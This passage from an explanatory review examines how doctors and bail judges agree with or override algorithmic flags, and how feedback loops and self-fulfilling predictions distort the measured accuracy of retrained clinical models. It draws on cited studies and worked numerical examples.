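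Doctors responded to 93% of the programme's alerts. When a patient had no earlier discussion on record, 54% of the doctors who responded chose to start one and another 24% asked palliative care to do so. Many doctors therefore responded to the alert by making a plan, and those plans very likely predicted the care that followed. The programme identified 13,976 candidates for these discussions, so the 1,830 alerts in the agreement study may not represent the rest.

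### Overrides of medication alerts

People who evaluate medication alerts often make the opposite mistake and treat a rejected alert as a doctor's error. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that appear when someone orders a drug. Depending on the study, doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers considered 29% to 100% of those overrides appropriate.

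One study of outpatient prescribing in the review shows that the two figures need not rise and fall together. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers considered appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

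Doctors rejected allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often. A hospital that wanted to reduce overrides should probably show fewer allergy alerts and find out why doctors ignore the kidney ones, but it might treat the two as the same problem if it looked only at how often doctors override them.

Reviewers usually decided whether an override was appropriate by reading the patient's chart and comparing the doctor's reason with criteria drawn from guidelines. They agreed closely with each other, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97, but this shows only that they applied their criteria consistently. The share of drug-interaction overrides they considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies, and different criteria may explain part of that range. Five of the 23 studies also looked at harm to patients, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides, which is better evidence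 than the kappas that the reviewers judged correctly.

A review of overrides alone leaves out the alerts that doctors accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* covers both accepted and overridden alerts. In the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined the records behind 382 alerts.

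| | Doctor accepted | Doctor overrode | Panel could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alert** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Irrelevant alert** | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors accepted 46% of the relevant alerts and only 2% of the irrelevant ones, or 4% if all six undecided cases were acceptances. The system looks like a complete failure only if it is judged by the overall override rate, which was 93%. The doctors' acceptance rates for relevant and irrelevant alerts differed by more than 40 points, which is far better discrimination than in the mortality study, where doctors agreed with 84% of flags.

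The panel found that the doctors had responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts. Someone who ignored every alert would have responded appropriately to 354 but missed all 28 that mattered. The doctors missed 15 of those 28, a poor result that neither the override rate nor the share of appropriate responses reveals.

These figures depend on a panel whose members often disagreed before they discussed a case. Their kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate. The records they read also showed what the doctor had done, which may have influenced their judgments. The researchers had chosen 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, so other alerts in the same hospital may perform better.

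### Judges who override bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city. A risk tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 54% of those recommendations, so their flag agreement rate was 46%. They overrode only 12% of recommendations to release.

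A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only overrides of the second kind test her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the 85% with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

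An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that share is rather uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate did not indicate skill. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among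 the better judges, but this finding is tentative because there were only 62 judges.

The city's judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants at length may learn more useful information. The tool also matters. The judge in Dane County was better at avoiding unnecessary cash bail than the Public Safety Assessment would have been.

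Judges can also agree more without deciding any better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates hardly changed. An evaluator who saw only the higher agreement rate might have concluded that the judges trusted the tool more.

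### When the decision hides the outcome

In bail research, a judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe, a problem called selective labels. Suppose judges detain 46 of 100 flagged defendants and release 54, of whom 16 commit misconduct. Researchers don't know how many of the 46 detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

| If released, the 46 detained defendants would have | PPV | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted |
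|---|---|---|---|
| All committed misconduct | 62% | 74% | 0% |
| Committed no misconduct | 16% | 0% | 55% |

The same records could therefore result from excellent or terrible judgement. A common way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that this can mislead because judges also respond to things the data leave out, such as a gang tattoo, so the people they jail may be more dangerous than their scores suggest.

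Angelova and colleagues got round the problem by using differences between judges. The court's rota assigned cases more or less at random among the judges on a given shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Yet some judges released little more than 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if judges released everyone. They did the same for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have performed.

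The actual misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, slightly higher than the estimated rate if everyone had been released. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the judges as a group jailed people who were slightly less risky than those they released.

This method needs many decision-makers, something close to random assignment, and some people lenient enough that the line does not have to extend far. Without random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Few hospitals or child-protection agencies assign cases almost at random. An agency could instead look for an outcome that it can observe whatever staff decide. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills used hospital records for both investigated and uninvestigated children. Hospitals can find out who died after any decision, though treatment that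 a flag prompts may prevent some of the deaths.

A fair test also requires that the expert have the same aim the tool was built for. The law in the mid-Atlantic city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could reasonably count a bad prediction as a bad decision. At sentencing, judges may also consider deterrence and just punishment, so a judge who rejects a flag may still agree with the prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

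### When expert and model read the same record

A doctor's agreement is good evidence that a flag is right only if her errors differ from the model's. Suppose a model wrongly flags 70 patients, and doctors who judge them from other evidence accept half of those flags, or 35. Now suppose 20 of the 70 have another person's cancer diagnosis in their records. Doctors who read the same records accept all 20 of those flags and half of the other 50, or 45 in total. The ten extra agreements make the model look more reliable, but they come from the same clerical errors as the flags.

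Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three influences on a judge's decision: recorded facts that the tool also has, facts that only the judge can see, and noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. A judge can correct a tool by using the shared facts better or by noticing something the tool lacks. But noise also causes overrides, and an override rate does not distinguish those overrides from useful ones.

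The usual remedy is blind review, in which a second expert judges the case without seeing the flag or the first expert's answer. But a reviewer who relies on the same faulty record will repeat its mistakes. Examining the patient or checking the original biopsy report helps more, but is expensive and so practical only for a sample of cases. Reviewers should not know the outcome either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which professional judges showed hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened.

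Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and random mistakes make experts look less discerning than they are. If reviewers mislabelled one flag in ten, Team A's acceptance rates would appear to be about 91% for right flags and 76% for wrong ones, so its measured discrimination would be 15 points instead of 20.

### When the expert's decision becomes the right answer

Some evaluations count a flag as right if the expert acted on it. This guarantees that experts accept every "right" flag and reject every "wrong" one, even if their judgement is poor.

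The same circularity can be harder to spot. A sepsis study might define sepsis partly by whether a doctor ordered antibiotics, and a doctor who believes a false alarm will order them. The child-protection tools in Colorado and Allegheny County predict removal to foster care, which officials decide on after an investigation, so a family that nobody investigates is unlikely to lose a child, whatever happens at home. Allegheny screeners followed faulty scores less often than correct ones, but even that finding is based on comparing their decisions with the score the model was meant to show, not with what happened to the children.

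An evaluator can avoid this by using an outcome that does not depend on the expert's decision, such as death or an injury that brings a child to hospital. Data on such outcomes can still be incomplete. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that rearrest depends on how many police an area has and that many crimes go unreported, so they have more confidence in studies that use missed court dates. An independent outcome may also differ from what the expert was considering. Death records are reliable, but they cannot show whether a patient who survived would have benefited from talking about the treatment she wanted.

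### Cases the model never flagged

Like the agreement rate, c and w leave out unflagged cases, so doctors can perfectly distinguish correct flags from wrong ones even when the model misses most of the patients in danger. In the Seoul hospital, 39,286 of 374,133 medication orders set off an alert. The panel reviewed only orders with alerts, so its results cannot show how many of the other 334,847 orders were dangerous.

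If the outcome is death, a hospital can look up which unflagged patients died. But if experts have to judge the outcome, the hospital has to take a sample of those patients, and missed cases may be so rare that a small sample includes none. Suppose 10 of 900 unflagged patients are in serious danger. A random sample of 100 would include about one of them on average, and nearly a third of the time it would include none.

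Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose 300 of the 900 patients have scores close to the threshold, and reviewers examine 100 of these and 50 of the other 600. Each missed case found in the first group represents 3 patients, and each one found in the second represents 12. If reviewers find three missed cases in the first group and none in the second, they would estimate 9 in total. Finding just one in the second group as well would raise the estimate to 21. The method is therefore least reliable for patients with low scores, where a missed case is most likely to reveal a kind of danger that the model cannot detect.

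## How acting on flags changes the data and the model

When hospitals retrain their models, they usually use records of patients whose doctors saw the flags. If the doctors acted on those flags, the new training data partly reflect the model's own output. This feedback loop can make a model seem to improve while it gets worse, or make a useful model seem to fail.

In a harmful feedback loop, the model flags a patient who would have recovered, and a doctor accepts the flag. The patient's outcome or record then comes to match the flag, so the case counts as a correct prediction. Retraining on that case makes the model more likely to flag similar patients.

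Sometimes the decision changes what happens to the patient. A doctor who believes that a patient is dying may switch from curative treatment to comfort care, and the patient dies. In other cases only the record changes, because the doctor enters a diagnosis that someone later treats as the right answer. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested software that alerted clinicians to diagnoses that seemed to be missing from patients' problem lists. Clinicians added the diagnosis in 22.1% of cases when they saw the alert, and in 2.3% when the software logged the alert but hid it. Many of the additions were probably correct, but a model trained on those lists would learn partly from the alerts.

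Software suggestions can also influence the people who create training data. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 clinicians to label medical terms in doctors' notes. When software had already filled in some labels, the clinicians accepted some wrong ones and added fewer of their own, but believed they had been thorough.

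### One round in numbers

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are truly high-risk. The model flags 700 of these and wrongly flags 1,800 of the other 9,000. Its PPV is 28%, its false positive rate is 20%, and its sensitivity, the share of truly high-risk patients it flags, is 70%. Experts accept 80% of the wrong flags, and the labels of those 1,440 patients change to high-risk.

measured PPV = (700 + 1,440) / 2,500 ≈ 86%

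measured sensitivity = (700 + 1,440) / (1,000 + 1,440) ≈ 88%

The measured false positive rate falls to about 5%, because only the 360 wrong flags that experts rejected still count as errors. The model seems better on all three measures, although it has not changed.

This apparent improvement can lead to more wrong flags even before anyone retrains the model. Suppose the hospital will accept a false positive rate of 20%. It measures a rate of only 5%, so it lowers the threshold until the model flags 20% of the 7,560 patients who still have low-risk labels, or 1,512. The model also still flags the 1,440 patients whose labels changed, so it flags 2,952 of the 9,000 truly low-risk patients. The actual false positive rate is 33%.

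The hospital could repeat this with new groups of similar patients. If f is the true false positive rate, t is the target and g is the share of wrong flags that become high-risk labels, then

next f = gf + t(1 − gf)

With a target of 20%, the true rate would rise as follows.

| Wrong flags that become high-risk labels | After one reset | After two resets | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 33% |
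| 80% | 33% | 41% | 56% |
| 100% | 36% | 49% | 100% |

The damage stays limited if only half of the wrong flags become labels, but if all of them do, the model ends up flagging everyone. This calculation assumes that the model always ranks patients in the same order, but retraining on the changed labels could also make the ranking worse.

### The 2020 simulation

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, gave an early demonstration of this loop using hospital data. They took 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died, and trained models to predict death. They set each model's threshold to give an initial false positive rate of 20%, then repeated four steps with each batch of new patients:

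1. The model predicts whether each patient will die.
2. When it wrongly predicts death, a simulated clinician accepts the prediction with a set probability, called the trust level.
3. Each accepted wrong prediction changes the patient's label from survival to death. All other labels stay correct.
4. The researchers update the model and reset the threshold to give the target false positive rate on the old and new data combined.

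Wrong predictions of survival never change a label, because Adam and colleagues assume that a patient who would die regardless of treatment still dies if the mistake leads doctors to treat them.

The researchers tested the updated models on separate patients with correct labels. For logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted risk factors, the false positive rate kept rising. The AUC stayed flat because the model still ranked patients in almost the same order, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

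Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also lost AUC. With the feedback loop, a forest trained on the earliest records and never updated did better than one updated every year, although yearly updates were clearly better without the loop. Models updated only on recent patients deteriorated fastest, because their training data no longer included correct labels from before the tool's launch to dilute the wrong ones.

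Adam and colleagues compared fixed levels of trust with trust that fell as the model made more errors. In the second version, the simulated clinician's trust was one minus the model's false positive rate, so the clinician would accept 70% of the wrong predictions from a model with a rate of 30%. Lower fixed trust slowed the deterioration. Falling trust also helped with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, but not with random forests. The researchers calculated trust from the original training patients, and the forest's false positive rate on those patients fell as its threshold rose, so the clinician trusted it more.

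Real doctors may get even less warning because they can't check the model against correct labels. In the worked example, the measured false positive rate also falls just when doctors should become more sceptical.

Adam and colleagues propose detecting the loop by testing whether sensitivity has risen significantly since launch, as it does from 70% to 88% in the worked example. With 1,000 training patients and an initial false positive rate of 20%, their test detected the loop after 20 new patients, before the true false positive rate had risen. With 100 training patients, it needed 30 new patients, and by then the true rate was 46%. The researchers had shuffled the records to remove changes over time, but in a working hospital sensitivity could also rise because patients were more obviously ill or the model had better laboratory data.

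Another approach is to remove suspect cases before each update. In tests, discarding every patient the model had flagged worked best, almost as well as removing exactly the mislabeled cases. Randomly discarding the excess deaths worked nearly as well, while discarding the flagged patients with the lowest scores helped less. But discarding flagged patients improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so breaking the loop may not explain the whole benefit. Discarding them also removes the patients about whom the hospital most needs to learn. In the worked example, only 4% of the 7,500 unflagged patients are high-risk, compared with 10% of all patients, so a model retrained only on unflagged patients would underestimate risk.

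### How often a wrong flag becomes a label

The simulation assumes that every accepted wrong flag becomes a positive label. In intensive care, this means that whenever a doctor accepts a wrong prediction of death, a patient who would have survived dies. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, and it is very pessimistic. A doctor might agree with a flag and order closer monitoring, or do nothing, and the patient would still recover.

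The share of wrong flags that change a label is therefore the share doctors accept multiplied by the share of those acceptances that change the label. If doctors accept 80% of the 1,800 wrong flags but only 5% of those acceptances change the label, 72 labels change instead of 1,440, and the measured PPV is 31% instead of 86%. An agreement rate alone doesn't measure the strength of the loop because it leaves out what happens after the doctor agrees.

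Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, varied how often errors became labels and found, as expected, that models deteriorated less when this happened less often. Preventing a random half of the errors from becoming labels worked better than raising the threshold to halve the false positive rate. They attribute this to the higher threshold removing only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some high-scoring ones.

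When the initial false positive rate was 20%, large neural networks deteriorated faster than logistic regression because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard methods of limiting this overfitting helped considerably. On a set of credit records, none of the methods tested for finding the wrong labels afterwards did better than chance. Recording useful information before the flag appears is probably easier than repairing the data later.

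### Self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction can help bring about the predicted outcome even if nobody retrains the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy near the end of life, so it uses a model to reserve treatment for those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

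Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 50 of the second survived for six months. Under the new policy, the first group still has 60 survivors, but the second has only 30. The 20 extra deaths widen the gap in survival between the groups, so the model predicts survival better and its AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65.

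Whether a higher AUC is a good sign depends on who received treatment before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which a model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
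| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Benefit | Harm |

Real hospitals rarely fit these conditions exactly, since doctors already treat some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for reviewing tools that hospitals have already introduced without a proper evaluation. The table still shows that a high AUC after launch does not mean a tool is safe.

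They also show that good calibration can be a bad sign. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. If it is calibrated both before and after launch, then in their setting either treatment has not changed or the changes have not affected the outcome. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions. This applies less clearly to mortality alerts that prompt conversations about care, since those conversations can help patients without changing when they die.

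Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model gives stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. If the machine later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would not find out, because it would not be offering them the machine.

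Researchers who study predictions that affect their own data call a model "performatively stable" if retraining leaves it unchanged. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes this from "performatively optimal", which means that the model makes the smallest possible error on the data its own use produces. The model in the transplant example could be stable while predicting 0% survival, because none of these patients would get the machine and none would survive. Its predictions for them would also be perfectly accurate, so neither term implies that the model is good for patients.

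Even when a flag doesn't change the outcome, acting on it can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a flagged patient who would have died anyway, the flag was right, but the record looks the same as that of a patient whom treatment would have saved.

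### When a right flag looks wrong

The opposite loop begins when a doctor acts on a correct flag. Treatment prevents the predicted outcome, and the evaluator counts the flag as a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and steroids and the patient's blood pressure stays normal, the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

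Suppose experts in the worked example accept the 1,440 wrong flags and 630 (90%) of the 700 right ones. The table compares the true figures with what an evaluator would measure in two situations. In the first, every accepted wrong flag becomes a high-risk label. In the second, treatment prevents the outcome for 420 of the 630 patients whose right flags the experts accepted.

| | True figure | Wrong flags become labels | Treatment prevents outcomes |
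|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 28% | 86% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 88% | 48% |
| Right flags accepted | 90% | 97% | 75% |
| Wrong flags accepted | 80% | 0% | 84% |
| Flag agreement rate | 83% | 83% | 83% |

The agreement rate is 83% in every scenario. When the wrong flags that experts accept are recorded as correct, their judgement seems nearly perfect. When treatment works, the flags for the patients it helped count as mistakes, so the experts seem to accept wrong flags more readily than right ones.

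Both loops can operate at once and mask each other's effects. If treatment prevented 420 outcomes and 420 wrong flags were recorded as positive labels, 840 labels would change, but the measured PPV and sensitivity would stay at 28% and 70%.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied this problem with CHARTwatch, a model that warns of deterioration on medical wards at a Toronto hospital. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians' agreement with alerts was associated with later clinical actions. However, when the researchers simulated different rates at which alerts prevent deterioration, the rate closest to what they observed was only 10%. They estimated that retraining on the affected records would lower the AUC by less than 2% each time, although the losses would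 add up.

Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate might help. This removes successful alerts that look like errors, but also genuine false alarms. The only flagged patients left in the new data are those who deteriorated, so the model could learn to overestimate the risk for similar patients.

The effect may be larger elsewhere. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports a simulation in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of low-risk patients it correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining. The loss was 8% to 15% when the mortality model was built after a kidney-injury model was in use. A hospital may therefore need to know which other tools influenced the patients in its training data.

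Retraining can also undo a successful intervention. Suppose a group of patients has a 28% risk without extra treatment, and flags prompt doctors to give treatment that lowers it to 11%. A new model trained on these patients estimates their risk at 11%, which is below the 25% threshold for a flag, so it no longer flags them. Doctors stop giving the extra treatment and the risk returns to 28%. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* describes the general problem, in which replacing a score that already guides care produces a poorly calibrated new model.

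### Correcting the measured accuracy

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating how many outcomes the tool prevented and adding them back:

true PPV = measured PPV − (tool's effect on the overall outcome rate / share of patients flagged)

In the example where treatment works, the tool lowers the outcome rate by 4.2 percentage points (420 of 10,000 patients) and flags 25% of patients. The measured PPV is 11.2%, so the true PPV is 11.2% + 4.2% / 0.25 = 28%. If acting on the flags had caused harm, the effect on the outcome rate would be positive, and the same formula would give a true PPV below the measured one.

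Estimating the tool's effect is the difficult part. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from how many more patients receive treatment after launch and how well the treatment works for them. This requires accounting for every important reason some patients get treatment and others don't, and no one can fully check from hospital records whether that has been done. Their method worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew the right answer.

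Accuracy among unflagged patients needs no correction if the tool affects care only through its flags. In the worked example, 4% of unflagged patients are high-risk whichever loop is operating. But experiments on responses to silent alarms suggest that doctors may also become less vigilant when no flag appears, which would change the outcomes of unflagged patients too.

### Telling the two loops apart

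An evaluator needs evidence that the flags could not have altered. There are three main sources.

| Evidence | If wrong flags become labels | If treatment prevents outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar flagged patients whose flags nobody saw | They have fewer recorded outcomes | They have more recorded outcomes |
| Labels from before launch | The retrained model wrongly flags more low-risk patients | The retrained model misses more high-risk patients |
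| Facts fixed before the decision | Many flags counted as right lack supporting evidence | Many flags counted as wrong have supporting evidence |

Randomly hiding some flags gives the clearest comparison here too, unless doctors apply what they have learned from visible flags to patients whose flags are hidden. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* found no statistically significant signs of this among clinicians treating kidney injury.

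A silent run before launch, in which nobody acts on the model's predictions, can supply labels that its flags haven't affected. For the same reason, it can't detect a feedback loop by itself, as Adam and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper. But the hospital can keep the patients from the silent run out of all later training and test each new version of the model on them. This test becomes less useful as treatments and patients change.

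Facts fixed before the decision help most when the flag concerns a condition the patient already has. A blood sample taken before antibiotics can show whether a patient had an infection, whatever the doctor did next, but no sample can show whether a patient who received comfort care would otherwise have survived. For such cases, Adam and colleagues suggest recording the clinician's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, for a random fraction of patients. The hospital can then exclude cases with unreliable predictions from retraining.

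Overridden flags make a biased comparison group because experts do not choose them at random. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from such cases, in which doctors treated patients despite a poor prognosis, and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In the worked example, experts reject 430 flags, of which 70 (16%) are right. An evaluator who used only those flags would underestimate the true PPV of 28%.

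When doctors agree with most flags, they leave few flagged patients untreated. If they treat every flagged patient, no one can observe what happens to these patients without treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes checking the model's accuracy among comparable patients instead of across all patients, and shows in simulations that too much trust in a model can delay discovering that it has deteriorated.

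These problems make published accuracy figures hard to interpret. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that 66% of studies carried out after launch did not report how accurate the model was in use. Of three that did, one reported an improvement and two marked declines. Without knowing how the flags affected treatment, readers can't tell whether the model whose reported accuracy improved was the best of the three.

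### The cost of withholding flags

Hiding flags may deprive patients of help. Ansari and colleagues warn that hiding them becomes harder to justify once doctors depend on a tool and it becomes part of standard care. Suppose the hospital in the worked example hides 5% of its 2,500 flags, or 125. If the full set of flags would prevent 420 outcomes, hiding 125 would lead to about 21 outcomes that the hospital could have prevented. If acting on wrong flags would instead cause 1,440 deaths, hiding 125 would prevent about 72 of them. The objection to hiding flags therefore holds only if the flags help patients, which the hospital may still be trying to find out.

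Even 125 hidden flags would be informative. If 28% of those patients had the outcome, the 95% interval would run from about 20% to 36%, enough to rule out a true PPV of 11% or 86%. It would not be enough to detect a small effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a formula for the number of cases needed to detect whether predictions change outcomes:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

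Here N is the number of cases in each group, s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them. The formula gives about 43 cases per group to distinguish 28% from 11%, and about 1,660 to distinguish 28% from 25%. With these minimum sample sizes, the expected result only just reaches significance, so a study would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly twice as many cases.

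Gower-Winter and Krempl randomise the predictions, which on a ward could mean telling doctors that a stable patient was dying. Hiding a random share of real flags avoids this. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that when an effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of cases, it may be inappropriate to use the model unless another method can detect the effect.

The comparison raises fewer ethical concerns if a hospital runs it before doctors come to depend on the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model and compare average patient outcomes, rather than rely on the model's apparent accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend such trials but warn that they can take years, by which time the hospital may need to retrain the model and test it again.

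## Interpreting a rate that rises or falls

A hospital's flag agreement rate depends on which patients the model flags and which doctors answer, as well as on how much doctors trust the model. The rate can therefore rise, say from 69% to 75% in a year, even if every doctor responds exactly as before, so a rise alone doesn't show that doctors have come to trust the model more.

### When the flags change but the experts don't

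Suppose doctors accept 90% of right flags and 60% of wrong ones all year, while the PPV rises from 30% to 50% because a bad flu season brings in sicker patients. By the acceptance formula, the agreement rates are

before: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 60% = 69%

after: 0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 60% = 75%

This is a composition effect, a change in the rate that comes from a different mix of cases. The rate would also have risen to 75% if the PPV had stayed at 30% and doctors had started accepting 69% of wrong flags. That would be concerning, but the click log would look the same.

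A steady rate can be misleading too. If the PPV rises to 50% while doctors' acceptance falls to 84% of right flags and 54% of wrong ones, the agreement rate stays at 69%. A hospital that knows which flags were right can separate the two effects:

change in agreement = (p₂ − p₁)(c̄ − w̄) + p̄(c₂ − c₁) + (1 − p̄)(w₂ − w₁)

Here p is the PPV, c and w are the shares of right and wrong flags that doctors accept, and a bar marks the average of the two periods. The first term is the composition effect, and the other two are the effects of changes in c and w. In the example with a steady rate, the composition effect raises the rate by 6 points, and the changes in c and w lower it by 6.

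A hospital without outcome data can compare agreement within score bands. In the earlier threshold example, the three bands had 50, 30 and 20 flags and agreement rates of 60%, 80% and 95%, or 73% overall. If the next year brings 30, 30 and 40 flags, the overall rate rises to 80% even though the rate within each band stays the same. This check assumes that a score means the same thing in both years, which may be false if the hospital has retrained the model on labels that the model's own flags altered.

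Override rates vary a good deal between types of case. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) analysed 102,887 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. Physicians overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. They overrode 86% of alerts for patients with cuts.

Even so, a fairly large change in the mix would have moved the overall rate only slightly. Physicians overrode 63.8% of all alerts. Without dose alerts, which made up two-thirds of the total, the rate would have been 60.9%. Without the patients in the two least severe groups, it would have been 61.9%. Neither change could account for a fall of 15 points.

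An agreement rate can also change because the mix of experts changes. The American Constitution Society (2018) notes that some judges follow a risk tool's recommendations most of the time and others only rarely, so a new rota could change a court's agreement rate without any judge changing their view of the tool. An evaluator can check for this by tracking the same experts over time.

Organisations can also change what they tell experts to do about a score. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, when judges received the same risk predictions but the recommendations attached to them changed. The recommendations had their own effect on the judges' decisions. If agreement jumps on the day a new recommendation takes effect, the judges' opinion of the predictions may not have changed.

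### False alarms and alert fatigue

People tend to respond less to a warning system that has often been wrong, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. For example, *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from bedside monitors in intensive care were false. Nurses faced an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or turned them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts.

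Alarm researchers have also described probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. If doctors did this exactly, the agreement rate would equal the PPV, so a fall in PPV from 50% to 30% would lower agreement by 20 percentage points. If they instead kept accepting 90% of correct flags and 60% of incorrect ones, the same fall would lower agreement by only 6 points.

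Doctors' rate of agreement can match the PPV even when they accept the wrong flags. If the PPV were 30% and doctors accepted 30% of the correct flags and 30% of the false ones, they would miss 70% of the flagged patients who were in danger.

Alert fatigue is often the first explanation for a falling rate, but the term covers at least two processes: overload, where clinicians receive too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, and desensitisation, where they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The data covered three and a half years and included about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and screening tests.

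The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit (for example, 14% instead of 20%). They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so being busy did not explain the pattern.

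These results fit the overload explanation, but they compare different clinicians and do not show what happens when one clinician starts receiving more reminders. Repeated reminders may also be a result of clinicians ignoring them, rather than the cause. If a doctor ignores a flu vaccine reminder, for example, the software may show it again at the next visit.

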